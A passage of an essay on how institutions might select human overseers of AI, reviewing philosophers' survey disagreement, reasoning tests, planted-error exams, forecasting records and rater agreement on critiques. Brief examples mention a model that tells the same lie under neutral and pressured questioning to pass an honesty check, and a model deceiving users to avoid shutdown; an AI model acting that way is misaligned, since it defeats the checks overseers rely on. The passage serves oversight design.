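If philosophers were gradually discovering the answers, their views would probably change over time. The 2020 survey repeated all thirty questions from 2009, so the answers from similar departments can be compared. (The percentages here are lower than those above because they count skipped questions and combined answers as "other".) Support for physicalism went from 56.5% to 57.4%, for moral realism from 56% to 60%, and for one-boxing from 21% to 20%, while support for two-boxing stayed at 31%. Among those who took a side on moral realism, the highest possible average accuracy rose from 67% to 70%.

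A few changes look larger. For example, the share who accepted classical logic fell from 52% to 40%. But most of that drop went to "other", and the second survey made it easier to choose more than one answer, so part of the change may come from the survey's format rather than from philosophers' views.

Among people who answered both surveys, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points relative to their rivals. This suggests that established philosophers rarely change their minds, though changes in opposite directions would cancel out. The largest shift was on the trolley problem, where the share in favour of turning the trolley fell from 92% to 86% among those who took a side.

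Even the drop in support for turning the trolley, the largest apparent change of opinion in eleven years, may be the same order effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found rather than a real change of mind. The footbridge case was new in 2020, and the order of the questions varied. Respondents who got the footbridge case first were about 12 points less likely to favour turning the trolley. If about half of all respondents got it first, this would lower the overall figure by about six points, the whole of the observed drop.

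That effect seems to be unusual. The organisers checked every pair of questions for order effects, making 9,900 comparisons at a threshold where chance alone would produce about one positive result. They found two, the trolley result and one involving two questions with no obvious connection. So the order of questions seems to matter little to philosophers' general positions, such as whether they are physicalists. But most of these questions are about theories rather than cases, so this doesn't show that verdicts on new cases would be equally stable.

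### Do the survey questions exaggerate the disagreement?

The ceiling on accuracy assumes that exactly one of the listed answers is true. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, accept the common complaint that the options were "often neither exclusive nor exhaustive". If the true answer isn't on the list, everyone who chose from the list is wrong, and the philosophers' accuracy is even lower than the ceiling. But if two answers can both be true, people who seem to disagree may both be right, and accuracy could be higher than the ceiling.

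Normative ethics is the clearest example in the first table of a question whose answers can be combined. About 15% of respondents did combine them, and one can consistently hold that outcomes, duties and character all matter to how we should live. So the 38% ceiling on the share of respondents who could be right means little for this question. By contrast, physicalism and its denial can't both be true, at least if everyone means the same thing by "physical".

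Chalmers thinks some philosophical disputes, especially about free will and language, arise because people use the same word with different meanings. Two philosophers may agree on everything about how human choices work and still disagree about whether to call them "free". An overseer who notices this can dissolve the dispute instead of taking a side. But Chalmers also thinks that a real disagreement often remains after both sides have explained their terms, and he finds it implausible that disputes about many moral questions, or about the relation between mind and body, are merely verbal.

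Another objection is that the survey's questions are a biased sample of those philosophers have worked on. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all began as parts of philosophy. When people find a reliable way to answer a philosophical question, it tends to move to a new discipline, leaving philosophers with the questions nobody can reliably answer. Judging philosophers only by those questions would understate their reliability, as it would for doctors judged only by the cases on which they disagree.

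This is a good reason not to read the percentages as philosophers' accuracy on every question they consider. But the remaining questions are the relevant ones for choosing overseers, who need to judge arguments for which no reliable method exists. The new disciplines also haven't always answered the old questions. As Chalmers notes, psychologists have discovered a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body.

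Some questions disappear because of work within philosophy itself. A post on OUPblog gives an example from the 1960s, when philosophers of history asked how there can be causes in history if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others then developed accounts of causation that connect causes with laws less directly, so the puzzle no longer arises in that form. This looks like limited progress, because philosophers gave up one assumption about causation without agreeing on what causation is. In 2020, 37% favoured accounts on which a cause makes a difference to its effect, 22% favoured accounts based on physical processes, and 21% thought that causation can't be explained in other terms.

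Chalmers similarly finds that philosophers agree most readily that some specific theory is false. His first example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which Gettier attacked. Yet in the 2020 survey, 24% of respondents accepted or leaned towards "justified true belief" as the analysis of knowledge. Some may have chosen it as the nearest label for a more complicated theory. But a competence test that required rejecting this theory would fail up to a quarter of professional philosophers.

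Philosophers may also agree about arguments while disagreeing about conclusions. An argument can give a neutral reader a reason to accept its conclusion even if committed opponents reject one of its premises, and Chalmers says that many philosophers can agree on which arguments are good in this sense. If their ratings of arguments do agree, philosophers would be more useful as overseers than their disagreement about conclusions suggests.

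### Would more agreement mean more truth?

Chalmers, who regards himself as fairly optimistic about philosophy, defends the claim that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions. By convergence he means an increase in agreement over some period on the questions that people considered big at its start. It counts as large if it matches the convergence in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. His argument has two premises:

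1. Philosophers have not converged on answers to their big questions nearly as much as scientists have on theirs.
2. If they have not converged that much on any answers, they have not converged that much on true answers.

The second premise could be false, even though it sounds trivial, because the standard is relative. If scientists had mostly come to agree on falsehoods, a little agreement on the truth among philosophers might be enough to match them. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely.

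Chalmers bases the first premise partly on the 2009 survey and partly on a comparison. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems. By the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached general agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Two lists can't represent two whole disciplines, and Hilbert may have chosen problems that seemed solvable. Still, it is hard to think of a list of big philosophical questions of which nearly as large a share has been solved.

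This is compatible with weaker convergence. Chalmers suggests that on the big questions of 1809, perhaps 10 to 20% more philosophers held true beliefs in 2009 than in 1809. To get this figure, he optimistically assumes that the views that became more popular, such as atheism and physicalism, are true, whereas a theist or a dualist would see the same change as a move away from the truth.

Chalmers's immediate explanation for the lack of agreement is that philosophical arguments usually have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. A philosopher who rejects a premise to save her theory may just end up with a more sophisticated theory, whereas a mathematician who rejects an ordinary axiom to avoid a theorem will persuade almost nobody. So philosophical arguments rule out crude versions of each view but not the main rival views themselves.

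It is less clear why the premises are so easy to reject. Peter van Inwagen and Colin McGinn suspect that humans aren't intelligent enough to answer the big questions. If so, choosing better overseers would achieve little on those questions, because even the best couldn't answer them. Van Inwagen argues that we can't be far above the required level of intelligence, given how little progress we have made. It would be a strange coincidence if we were exactly at that level, so he concludes that we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be only just intelligent enough for a great deal of science and mathematics, so being only just intelligent enough for philosophy would be no stranger. He leaves open whether we are at the required level or below it.

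Smith questions whether agreement would be worth having. She starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. So a majority verdict is good evidence only if the voters are fairly independent and, on average, better than chance.

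Philosophers read and influence one another, but Smith thinks they may still be independent enough, because they usually weigh the arguments for themselves. She doubts their competence, however. People tend to find, produce and accept arguments for what they already believe, which psychologists call myside bias. In a 1979 experiment, people read one study suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters of the death penalty found the first more convincing, and opponents the second. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this bias. So philosophers with strong convictions will often keep the views they started with, and their majority will be right only if most of them started with the right view.

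Scientists have the same bias, but Smith points out that experiments can eventually correct it. Supporters of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, revised their theory for years until they could no longer fit it to the results. Philosophers often disagree even about what counts as evidence, which makes it easier for them to keep a favourite view.

Smith concludes that agreement among philosophers gives us no reason to believe what they agree on. This seems too strong for questions on which people have no early convictions, and she accepts that highly abstract questions are less exposed to myside bias. Her argument also suggests that changes of mind may be better evidence, because myside bias can't easily explain why philosophers abandon views they have publicly defended, as Frank Jackson did when he gave up his own famous argument against physicalism. If most such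 changes on a question went the same way, that would be more informative than the number of people on each side, although fashion could also produce them.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* takes a more hopeful view, proposing that we look for progress in small research communities rather than in the whole profession. It suggests that some of these communities may, in a sense, have already answered many big questions. This is compatible with all the survey results, since a divided profession can contain a group that is right. But rival communities can each agree internally on opposite answers, so an outsider who wants to defer to the right one needs some way other than internal agreement to recognise it.

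## Can philosophical skill be tested on problems with known answers?

Surveys of philosophers' opinions can't show who judges best, because there is no answer key. Some other problems have known answers. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. If philosophers do better than other people on such problems, and if people who do well on them also judge philosophical arguments well, an institution could use an ordinary exam to look for overseers.

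### Where philosophers score higher

The bat-and-ball problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In 2010, Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that people with more philosophical training were less likely to give the tempting answer. Byrd reports a replication in *Certain Philosophical Views Correlate with Reasoning Errors …even among PhDs*. People who had a philosophy PhD or were working towards one did modestly better than the rest of the sample, by 0.32 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average philosopher would beat about 63% of the others. Many of the philosophers still got one or two of the questions wrong.

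The psychologist Deanna Kuhn tested a skill closer to an overseer's. For her 1991 book *The Skills of Argument*, she interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69 about why released prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. Each person proposed a theory, gave evidence for it, described what someone who disagreed might say, and replied. Baron (1992), reviewing the book in *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, reports that only about half of the answers succeeded. When asked for evidence, many people just retold their theory as a story. Kuhn also interviewed five philosophy graduate students, who succeeded on every question.

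Five people is a very small group, but luck probably doesn't explain the result. College-educated people succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than those without a college education, so they probably succeeded a little over 60% of the time. Five people with that success rate would all succeed on any one skill about one time in ten. They would rarely all succeed on every skill, unless people who are good at one tend to be good at the others.

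At the end of the interview, Kuhn showed people evidence that was essentially useless. One item was a story about a single person that mentioned no causes. Another described a study of 25 prisoners or pupils with no comparison group, in which different experts found support for three different causes. Most people thought this evidence supported their own theory, and only the philosophy students consistently called it useless. Baron wonders what they would have said about useful evidence. Kuhn didn't show them any, so someone who dismisses all evidence would have got a perfect score.

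Baron also questions some of the marking. Kuhn didn't treat an explanation of how a cause produces its effect as evidence, but such an explanation can make a theory more credible. For example, the claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer would be easier to believe if living tissue contained particles that respond to magnets. Philosophers may have done well partly because they had learned to draw the same distinctions as Kuhn.

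In *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot tested how well people handle misleading associations of words. Both "see" and "be aware of" initially suggest that the object is in front of the person. Readers have to drop this suggestion to make sense of "Chuck is aware of the spot on the wall behind him". Philosophers with PhDs rated sentences like this as more plausible than psychology undergraduates did, so they seem to have been better at dropping the suggestion.

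The philosophers were no better than the undergraduates at judging sentences like "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him", which means that Jack knows what problems he had in the past. Both groups rated the plausibility of such sentences as about neutral, although other undergraduates had found the plain paraphrases clearly plausible. Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot think the visual sense of "see" is so dominant that even skilled readers can't fully suppress it. This matters because thought experiments often use familiar words in unusual senses. The comparison with undergraduates doesn't show whether studying philosophy or having more education gave the philosophers their advantage on the easier sentences.

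### Does philosophy improve reasoning, or attract good reasoners?

Prinzing and Vazquez mention in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025) that they once gave a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, and the students already scored far above the general population. In their 2024 review of existing research, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, they had found no strong evidence either way.

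They then analysed surveys of 649,511 American students, 4,843 of whom majored in philosophy. Since nobody can assign students to majors at random, they compared students who had similar scores before university. For example, some philosophy and history majors arrive with the same score on the SAT, a university admissions test. These two groups should do equally well on average when they graduate if philosophy majors do well later only because they were better to begin with, and the SAT captures that difference. A regression makes this comparison for all the students at once by predicting the later score from the earlier score and the major.

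After this adjustment, philosophy majors averaged 573 out of 800 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, compared with 540 for everyone else (a difference of 0.48 standard deviations). On the LSAT, a law school admissions test that consists mostly of logical reasoning, they averaged 157 compared with 155 (0.35 standard deviations). Philosophy ranked first on both among the 57 majors with enough students to compare. On the quantitative part of the GRE, it ranked 30th, and philosophy majors did no better than other students. This makes it less likely that they were just better at taking tests than their SAT scores suggested.

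The adjustment removes only the advantages that show up in SAT scores, and Prinzing and Vazquez point out that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning. To take invented numbers, suppose philosophy majors start out half a standard deviation ahead in logic but only a quarter ahead on the SAT, and that students who score one standard deviation higher on the SAT are on average 0.6 higher in logic. The adjustment then subtracts 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 from their lead in logic. That leaves 0.35, the whole gap on the LSAT, even if their courses taught them nothing. The published results don't exclude these numbers. So the LSAT result is what we would expect if philosophy attracts people with a talent for logic that the SAT mostly doesn't measure.

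Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT. Perhaps only the best of them took it, which would raise their average. Prinzing and Vazquez checked for this and found that high SAT scores predicted taking the LSAT no more strongly among philosophy majors than among other students. But this check can't detect differences in motivation or in abilities the SAT doesn't measure. They suggest giving students the same logic test at the start and end of university, which would deal with the differences in ability.

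Philosophy probably both attracts good reasoners and improves them somewhat, though the evidence that it attracts them is stronger. An institution that is hiring doesn't need to know how much each effect contributes, because a degree can be a useful marker of reasoning ability either way. The cause matters if the institution is considering training its own overseers. But a degree is a weak marker. When two groups differ by half a standard deviation, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other only about 64% of the time. The institution would learn more by testing the candidates directly.

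### An argument with a planted error

One test is to hide errors in arguments and see who finds them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of solutions and arguments with known errors, on subjects ranging from medicine to computer programming. For the science collection, specialists, most of them with PhDs, started from wrong solutions drafted by a language model and rewrote most of these to make the mistakes subtle enough to fool non-experts with internet access. Each solution was supposed to have one clear first error, so that other specialists would agree on where it went wrong.

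An exam for overseers could use the honesty test in the same way. Here is a sound argument:

1. Every honest model gives matching answers in the neutral setting and under pressure.
2. This model's answers don't match.
3. So this model isn't honest.

To plant an error, the examiner changes the last two steps:

1. Every honest model gives matching answers in the neutral setting and under pressure.
2. This model's answers match.
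3. So this model is honest.

Step 3 of the second argument doesn't follow, because a model that tells the same lie in both settings is consistent with both premises. Candidates would get credit only if they picked out step 3 and explained the problem. A real exam would spread the argument over two pages of prose and show each candidate only one version.

The exam needs sound arguments too, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything gets a perfect score. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each read 20 flawed arguments and 20 sound ones. The last column is the percentage of flawed arguments each reviewer flagged minus the percentage of sound arguments they flagged.

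| Reviewer | Flawed arguments flagged | Sound arguments flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 17 | 11 | 30 |
| Careful | 14 | 2 | 60 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the percentage of correct verdicts doesn't always solve the problem. In the medical collection, Recchia and colleagues used a language model's answers to 222 difficult questions, and 160 of the answers were flawed. A clinician rejected 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the correct ones, and so judged 58% correctly. Someone who rejected every answer without reading it would have judged 72% correctly, because most of them were flawed. The scoring in the table gives the clinician 36 points and the person who reads nothing 0.

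An institution that considers missed errors worse than false alarms can give detections more weight. But if it gives them enough weight, the reviewer who flags everything scores highest again, and the institution could get the same result by rejecting all the work unread.

It also matters whether reviewers reject an argument for the right reason. The clinician baseline identified the right problem in only 34% of the flawed medical answers that Recchia and colleagues scored in this way. In the programming collection, experts looked for mistakes in explanations of whether a piece of code worked. When an explanation's verdict was wrong, the experts' account of the mistake matched the reference account 60% of the time. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was bad, the accounts matched only 26% of the time. Experts may disagree more about what counts as the mistake when the verdict is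 right, which could explain some of this gap. But Recchia and colleagues also saw people miss subtle errors when the conclusion was correct. An overseer who already believes that a model is honest could easily miss the flaw in a bad argument for its honesty, so the exam should include bad arguments for conclusions that the candidates accept.

A good exam of this kind would take a lot of expert time to prepare. The clinicians who checked the medical questions spent a median of 29 minutes on each, and for 97 of the original 319 questions, neither of the two who answered chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their results. The exam would also have to be long. Someone who catches 70% of errors on average could easily catch from 10 to 18 out of 20, so a short exam would often rank candidates wrongly. And candidates couldn't take it at home, because by early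 2025 leading AI models matched or beat the human experts on most of these collections.

Arguments that everyone accepts as sound are especially hard to find in philosophy. A good philosopher might flag the first argument above because she doubts step 1. An honest model could sincerely change its mind between the two settings, for instance. Her objection is reasonable, but under the answer key it would be a false alarm. The examiner can avoid this by telling candidates to take the premises for granted, but then the exam tests only whether they can follow an inference.

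### Probability problems and forecasts

Standard problems in logic and probability have undisputed answers. For example, an examiner could ask how likely a particular model is to deceive its users and, forty questions later, how likely it is to deceive them to avoid being shut down. The second probability can't be higher than the first, whatever the model does. But candidates can practise such problems, and anyone who has read a popular book on psychology may recognise the bat-and-ball problem. The problems may also be too easy to reveal differences between good candidates, as Kuhn's interview was for her five philosophers.

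Forecasting questions are harder to prepare for because nobody knows the answers when candidates respond. The Good Judgment Project was one of several research groups that competed to predict the same world events in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* explains that the project sought to identify highly skilled forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. It could then develop their skills and give their forecasts more weight when combining them with other people's.

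The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25, so, like the reviewer who flags everything, she gains nothing by treating every case the same.

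If the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had only been lucky, their accuracy would have dropped back towards the average the following year. The project put its best performers into elite teams each year, and they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics. This is good evidence that a track record reveals skill, though the teams and the extra motivation probably helped too. According to a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, and the markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. AI Impacts takes these percentages to refer to lower Brier scores.

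It is less clear that superforecasters beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* rejects the common claim that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts, because the figure comes from a comparison that used the project's best method of combining forecasts. The paper found few studies that compare skilled generalists with experts, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. A good record is therefore a stronger reason to prefer one forecaster to another than to prefer a forecaster to someone who knows the subject.

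A forecasting record also takes a long time to build, so an institution that needs overseers next month can only use existing records, and most philosophers don't have one.

### Would success carry over to questions without an answer key?

An exam is useful for choosing overseers only if it requires some of the same skills as the job. The table compares an overseer's tasks with what the two most promising tests measure.

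| What the overseer has to do | Planted errors | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a step doesn't follow | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Notice that a word has changed its meaning | Yes, if the examiner plants such errors | Rarely |
| Decide how confident to be | Only if candidates give probabilities | Yes |
| Judge whether a premise is plausible | Only where experts know the answer | Yes, for claims about events |
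| Decide whether a concept fits a new kind of case | No | No |

The last row is the most worrying. In the original honesty case, the company had to decide whether misleading people with true sentences is compatible with honesty. Someone could find every planted error, forecast very well, and still have poor judgment on that question.

An exam can test a skill that the job requires and still be a weak predictor of good judgment on the job. Suppose exam scores correlate at 0.8 with skill at following arguments, and this skill correlates at 0.5 with good judgment on conceptual questions. If the exam and the job have nothing else in common, exam scores will correlate with good judgment at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

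Expertise in other fields is usually narrow, which is a reason to expect little transfer. Chess masters, as Schunn and Anderson explain in *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, are thought to rely on tens or hundreds of thousands of chess patterns, which are no use to them elsewhere. Skill at finding errors may be similarly narrow. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3-mini was among the best at finding errors in medicine and programming but did rather badly on law. People may differ from AI models here, but an institution shouldn't assume that someone who finds mistakes in proofs will also find them in arguments about honesty.

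Kuhn's interviews, by contrast, suggest that philosophers' skill isn't tied to the topics they study. *The role of expertise* (1991), a chapter of her book, compares philosophers, as experts in reasoning itself, with five parole officers and five teachers, who knew a lot about returning to crime and failing at school. Baron reports that familiarity with a subject made no difference to how well people argued about it. The philosophers had no special knowledge of any of the three subjects they were asked about and still did perfectly. But these questions were about the causes of social problems, and everyone can agree what relevant evidence on those would look like. Philosophers often can't agree what would count as relevant evidence on their own questions.

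There is also some evidence that forecasting skill transfers to other tasks. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave superforecasters laboratory tasks that didn't involve predicting events. The tasks tested whether people's judgments obeyed the rules of logic and probability, and whether they treated similar things alike and distinguished different ones. Superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. This suggests that accurate forecasting goes with more orderly judgment in general, though orderly judgments can still be wrong.

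If reasoning skill carried over to philosophical questions, philosophers who score well on reasoning tests should tend to hold different views from those who score badly, and their views should more often be true. Byrd found some differences, but they were tiny. Philosophers who gave more of the tempting wrong answers on the tests leaned slightly more towards theism and were slightly less willing to turn the trolley. Byrd's *Great Minds do not Think Alike* replicated many such correlations in two later studies with 1,299 people, but most of them disappeared after controlling for other differences between people. The remaining correlations don't show which views are true. An institution that chose overseers using the test would get slightly more atheists, which would be an improvement only if atheism is true.

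Skill at formal problems doesn't seem to produce agreement either. Logicians are presumably better at logic problems than almost anyone, yet in the 2020 survey they were more divided than other philosophers over whether classical logic is correct.

A good score on finding planted errors is a reason to trust someone to notice internal flaws in an argument, which is a large part of an overseer's work. It is a much weaker reason to trust their judgment of a disputed premise. An institution could use such an exam to exclude people who miss obvious mistakes or often report mistakes that aren't there, without assuming that the highest scorer is the best philosopher.

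A direct test of transfer would need questions that people argued about before there was an accepted method for answering them, but that have one now. Researchers could give the old arguments to people who don't know the answers, and check whether those who are good at spotting planted errors also favour the side that proved right. Even this test might overestimate transfer, because questions that eventually get an answer may be easier to judge than those that never do.

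## Do skilled judges agree about the quality of arguments?

Nobody has an answer key for disputed premises, so an exam with planted errors can't test how well people judge them. But several people can score the same argument separately, which shows whether they agree. If their scores differ widely, at least some of the judges are wrong, as with philosophers who disagree about a conclusion. Cooper and colleagues tested this with philosophical arguments. They expected good agreement because they think arguments are easier and less controversial to judge than conclusions.

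In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that our intuitions about trolley cases depend on more than consequences, or he could raise the problem of infinite utilities. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree about how these objections compare. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them, but the trolley objection is more central because it attacks the idea that only consequences matter. However, Bob can make the infinity objection very hard to dispute, while the trolley objection will always rely on intuition.

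Cooper and colleagues argue that such judgements are possible. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. But generations of philosophers have already picked out the arguments in textbooks. Agreement that a famous argument matters doesn't show that two people would agree about one they haven't seen before, which is what an overseer usually has to judge.

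### Scoring a critique

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts. Each text defends a position in a subject such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind or politics, and most come from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people scored critiques from 0 to 1 in several respects, without being told where each critique came from. A short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to score.

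The two most important scores are centrality and strength. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying them gives the share of a reader's confidence in the position that the critique should remove.

Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, independently of each other, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X would lower the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and centrality times strength is 1/6. The probability of Z then falls by a sixth, to 62.5%.

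In the honesty case, a critic who doubts that neutral answers reveal what the model believes attacks a premise the argument needs, so the criticism has a centrality of 1. If a critic says the test needed a few more questions, that criticism has low centrality, even if everyone agrees with it.

The raters also scored correctness (how much of the critique is true), clarity, "dead weight" (how much is padding) and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. They also gave an overall score, which starts from the product of strength and centrality and adjusts for things like insight and errors. Appeals to authority add nothing to the strength score. A critique that attacks dualism only by saying that most philosophers reject it gets a zero, so raters can't reward critiques just for siding with the majority.

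One text in the dataset is about the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a moral conclusion. Its author offers this as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

One critic replies that premise 1 already contains an "ought", and another replies that premise 2 does. The replies look similar, but three raters gave the reply about premise 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the reply about premise 2 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

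Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks all morality is nonsense could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Premise 2 implies that if Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Someone who thinks all morality is nonsense would have to reject this once they learned that she has moral beliefs. Both critiques got full marks for centrality because either would ruin the argument if it were right. A rater could give these scores and still believe that some other argument gets from descriptive premises to a moral conclusion.

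### Six raters and 52 critiques

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues randomly picked 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Linh Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23. At this stage, the raters did not see each other's ratings. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, and more time in writing, discussing and revising their ratings. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed.

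The main measure is the distance between two sets of ratings for the same critique, where 0 means the ratings are identical. Half of the distance is the gap between the overall scores. The other half is a weighted average of the gaps between the other scores, with the most weight on the product of strength and centrality. Two people who differ by 0.1 on everything are 0.1 apart. If the person whose ratings serve as the standard found the critique too unclear, only clarity and the overall score count.

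The measure uses the product of strength and centrality because people often divide the same judgement differently between the two. For one critique of a voting system, Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave an overall score of 0.35.

The table shows how far various ratings were, on average, from the average of everyone's final ratings.

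| Ratings | Distance from the average final rating |
|---|---|
| Each rater's first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater |
| Each rater's final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069, depending on the rater |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after checking them again, before any discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5, the best AI judge at the time | 0.169 |

These figures slightly overstate how closely the raters agreed, because each rater's own final rating is included in the average. With four raters, each person's distance from that average is a quarter smaller than their distance from the average of the other three. A final distance of 0.06 therefore means that a rater was about 0.08 from the average of the other three.

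A different comparison avoids this problem. Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques, and Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average. The average difference was 0.151 for Nguyen on 103 critiques and 0.159 for Kastner on 127. These figures are probably closer to what an institution would get from two overseers who each read an argument once. This is good agreement for philosophy, but differences this large matter near a fixed bar. If one overseer gives an argument 0.45 and another gives it 0.6, they will make opposite decisions when the bar is 0.5. Cooper and colleagues also found that scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 were harder to determine than very high or very low ones. Two raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 in this range and could find no concrete reason why.

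Most of the big initial disagreements arose because raters had read the text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critic. The raters reduced almost all of them to at most 0.3. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether the critic's conclusion was true eventually agreed closely about how strong the critique was. This is what one would expect if arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but it is a single case.

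Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another involved a text arguing that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can reduce freedom. A critic of the text imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the first free to walk. The raters gave overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the example.

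The last was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating people if necessary. The critic objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken this objection into account.

The disagreement about legs is the most worrying for oversight. The raters were scoring an argument that depended on a verdict about an imagined case, so their intuitions about the case affected their scores. The same would happen if someone objected to the honesty test by pointing out that a model can mislead people with true sentences. A rater who doesn't consider such a model dishonest will find the objection weak. Cooper and colleagues admit that their own intuitions influenced their ratings of such arguments. They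 found that this caused much less disagreement than interpretation did, but acknowledge that other raters might have produced a different result.

### Correction or conformity?

The raters' scores moved closer together during the discussion, but this can happen without anyone learning anything. For example, four people might score a critique 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, get tired of arguing and settle on 0.5. Their average distance from the final score would fall from 0.2 to 0, even if the critique deserved 0.9.

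The best evidence that the raters weren't simply giving in to one another is Cooper's recheck of her own ratings. She rechecked nearly all of them before seeing her colleagues' scores, and this reduced her distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. Part of the drop is automatic, since her final ratings count towards the average and presumably stayed close to her rechecked ones. She could also consult the ratings of AI judges, though these seemed to help little compared with checking again. Still, the size of the drop suggests that many of the early differences were oversights that a careful person can find alone. An institution could get some of this benefit with little extra work by asking overseers to look at their scores again a few days later.

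It is less clear how well the result would carry over to other people. Four of the six raters wrote the paper, and they knew one another. They had devised the scoring rules together and written some of the critiques. They report that their own long critiques were almost always strong, that the AI-written ones were disproportionately weak, and that a rater could often tell when an AI had written a critique. Raters who share a taste for a certain kind of argument would agree about such a collection even if their taste were bad. Most of the raters also knew which ratings were part of the test, which may have made them more careful than usual.

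Outside the test, the dataset mostly records one person's judgement. Cooper provided 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and nobody else rated most of the critiques. Anyone who uses her ratings as an answer key is mainly testing agreement with her, though this doesn't make the ratings bad.

A better experiment would use two panels that have never met. Each would rate the same critiques, discuss them and revise its ratings. If discussion corrects mistakes, the two panels' ratings should move closer together. If it only produces conformity, each panel will agree internally while the gap between the panels stays the same. The panels should have different training, because two groups from the same intellectual circle could share the same mistakes.

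Even that would show only that the panels agree. All three raters who scored the attack on Aunt Dahlia's second premise gave it full marks for strength, but a philosopher could still reply that the statement "all of her beliefs are true" has no moral consequences by itself, since she might have no moral beliefs. Whether it counts as a moral claim would then depend on how one classifies sentences that have moral consequences only in combination with others. The raters may be right, but their agreement doesn't show that this reply fails.

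### Referees and graders

Philosophers judge arguments when they referee papers and mark essays. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Schwitzgebel says that providing "evidence about evidence" is an increasingly important function of journals. A paper's appearance in a leading journal shows that several experts thought it worth publishing. How much readers can learn from this depends partly on whether other experts would have agreed. There are few figures on how much philosophy's referees or graders agree, so the closest comparisons come from other fields.

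In *BenGER* (2026), three people graded each of 15 AI-written solutions to German legal cases without seeing one another's grades. The reliability of a single person's grade was 0.69. Roughly, this means that 69% of the variation in grades came from differences between the solutions and the rest from the graders. The reliability of the three grades averaged together was 0.87.

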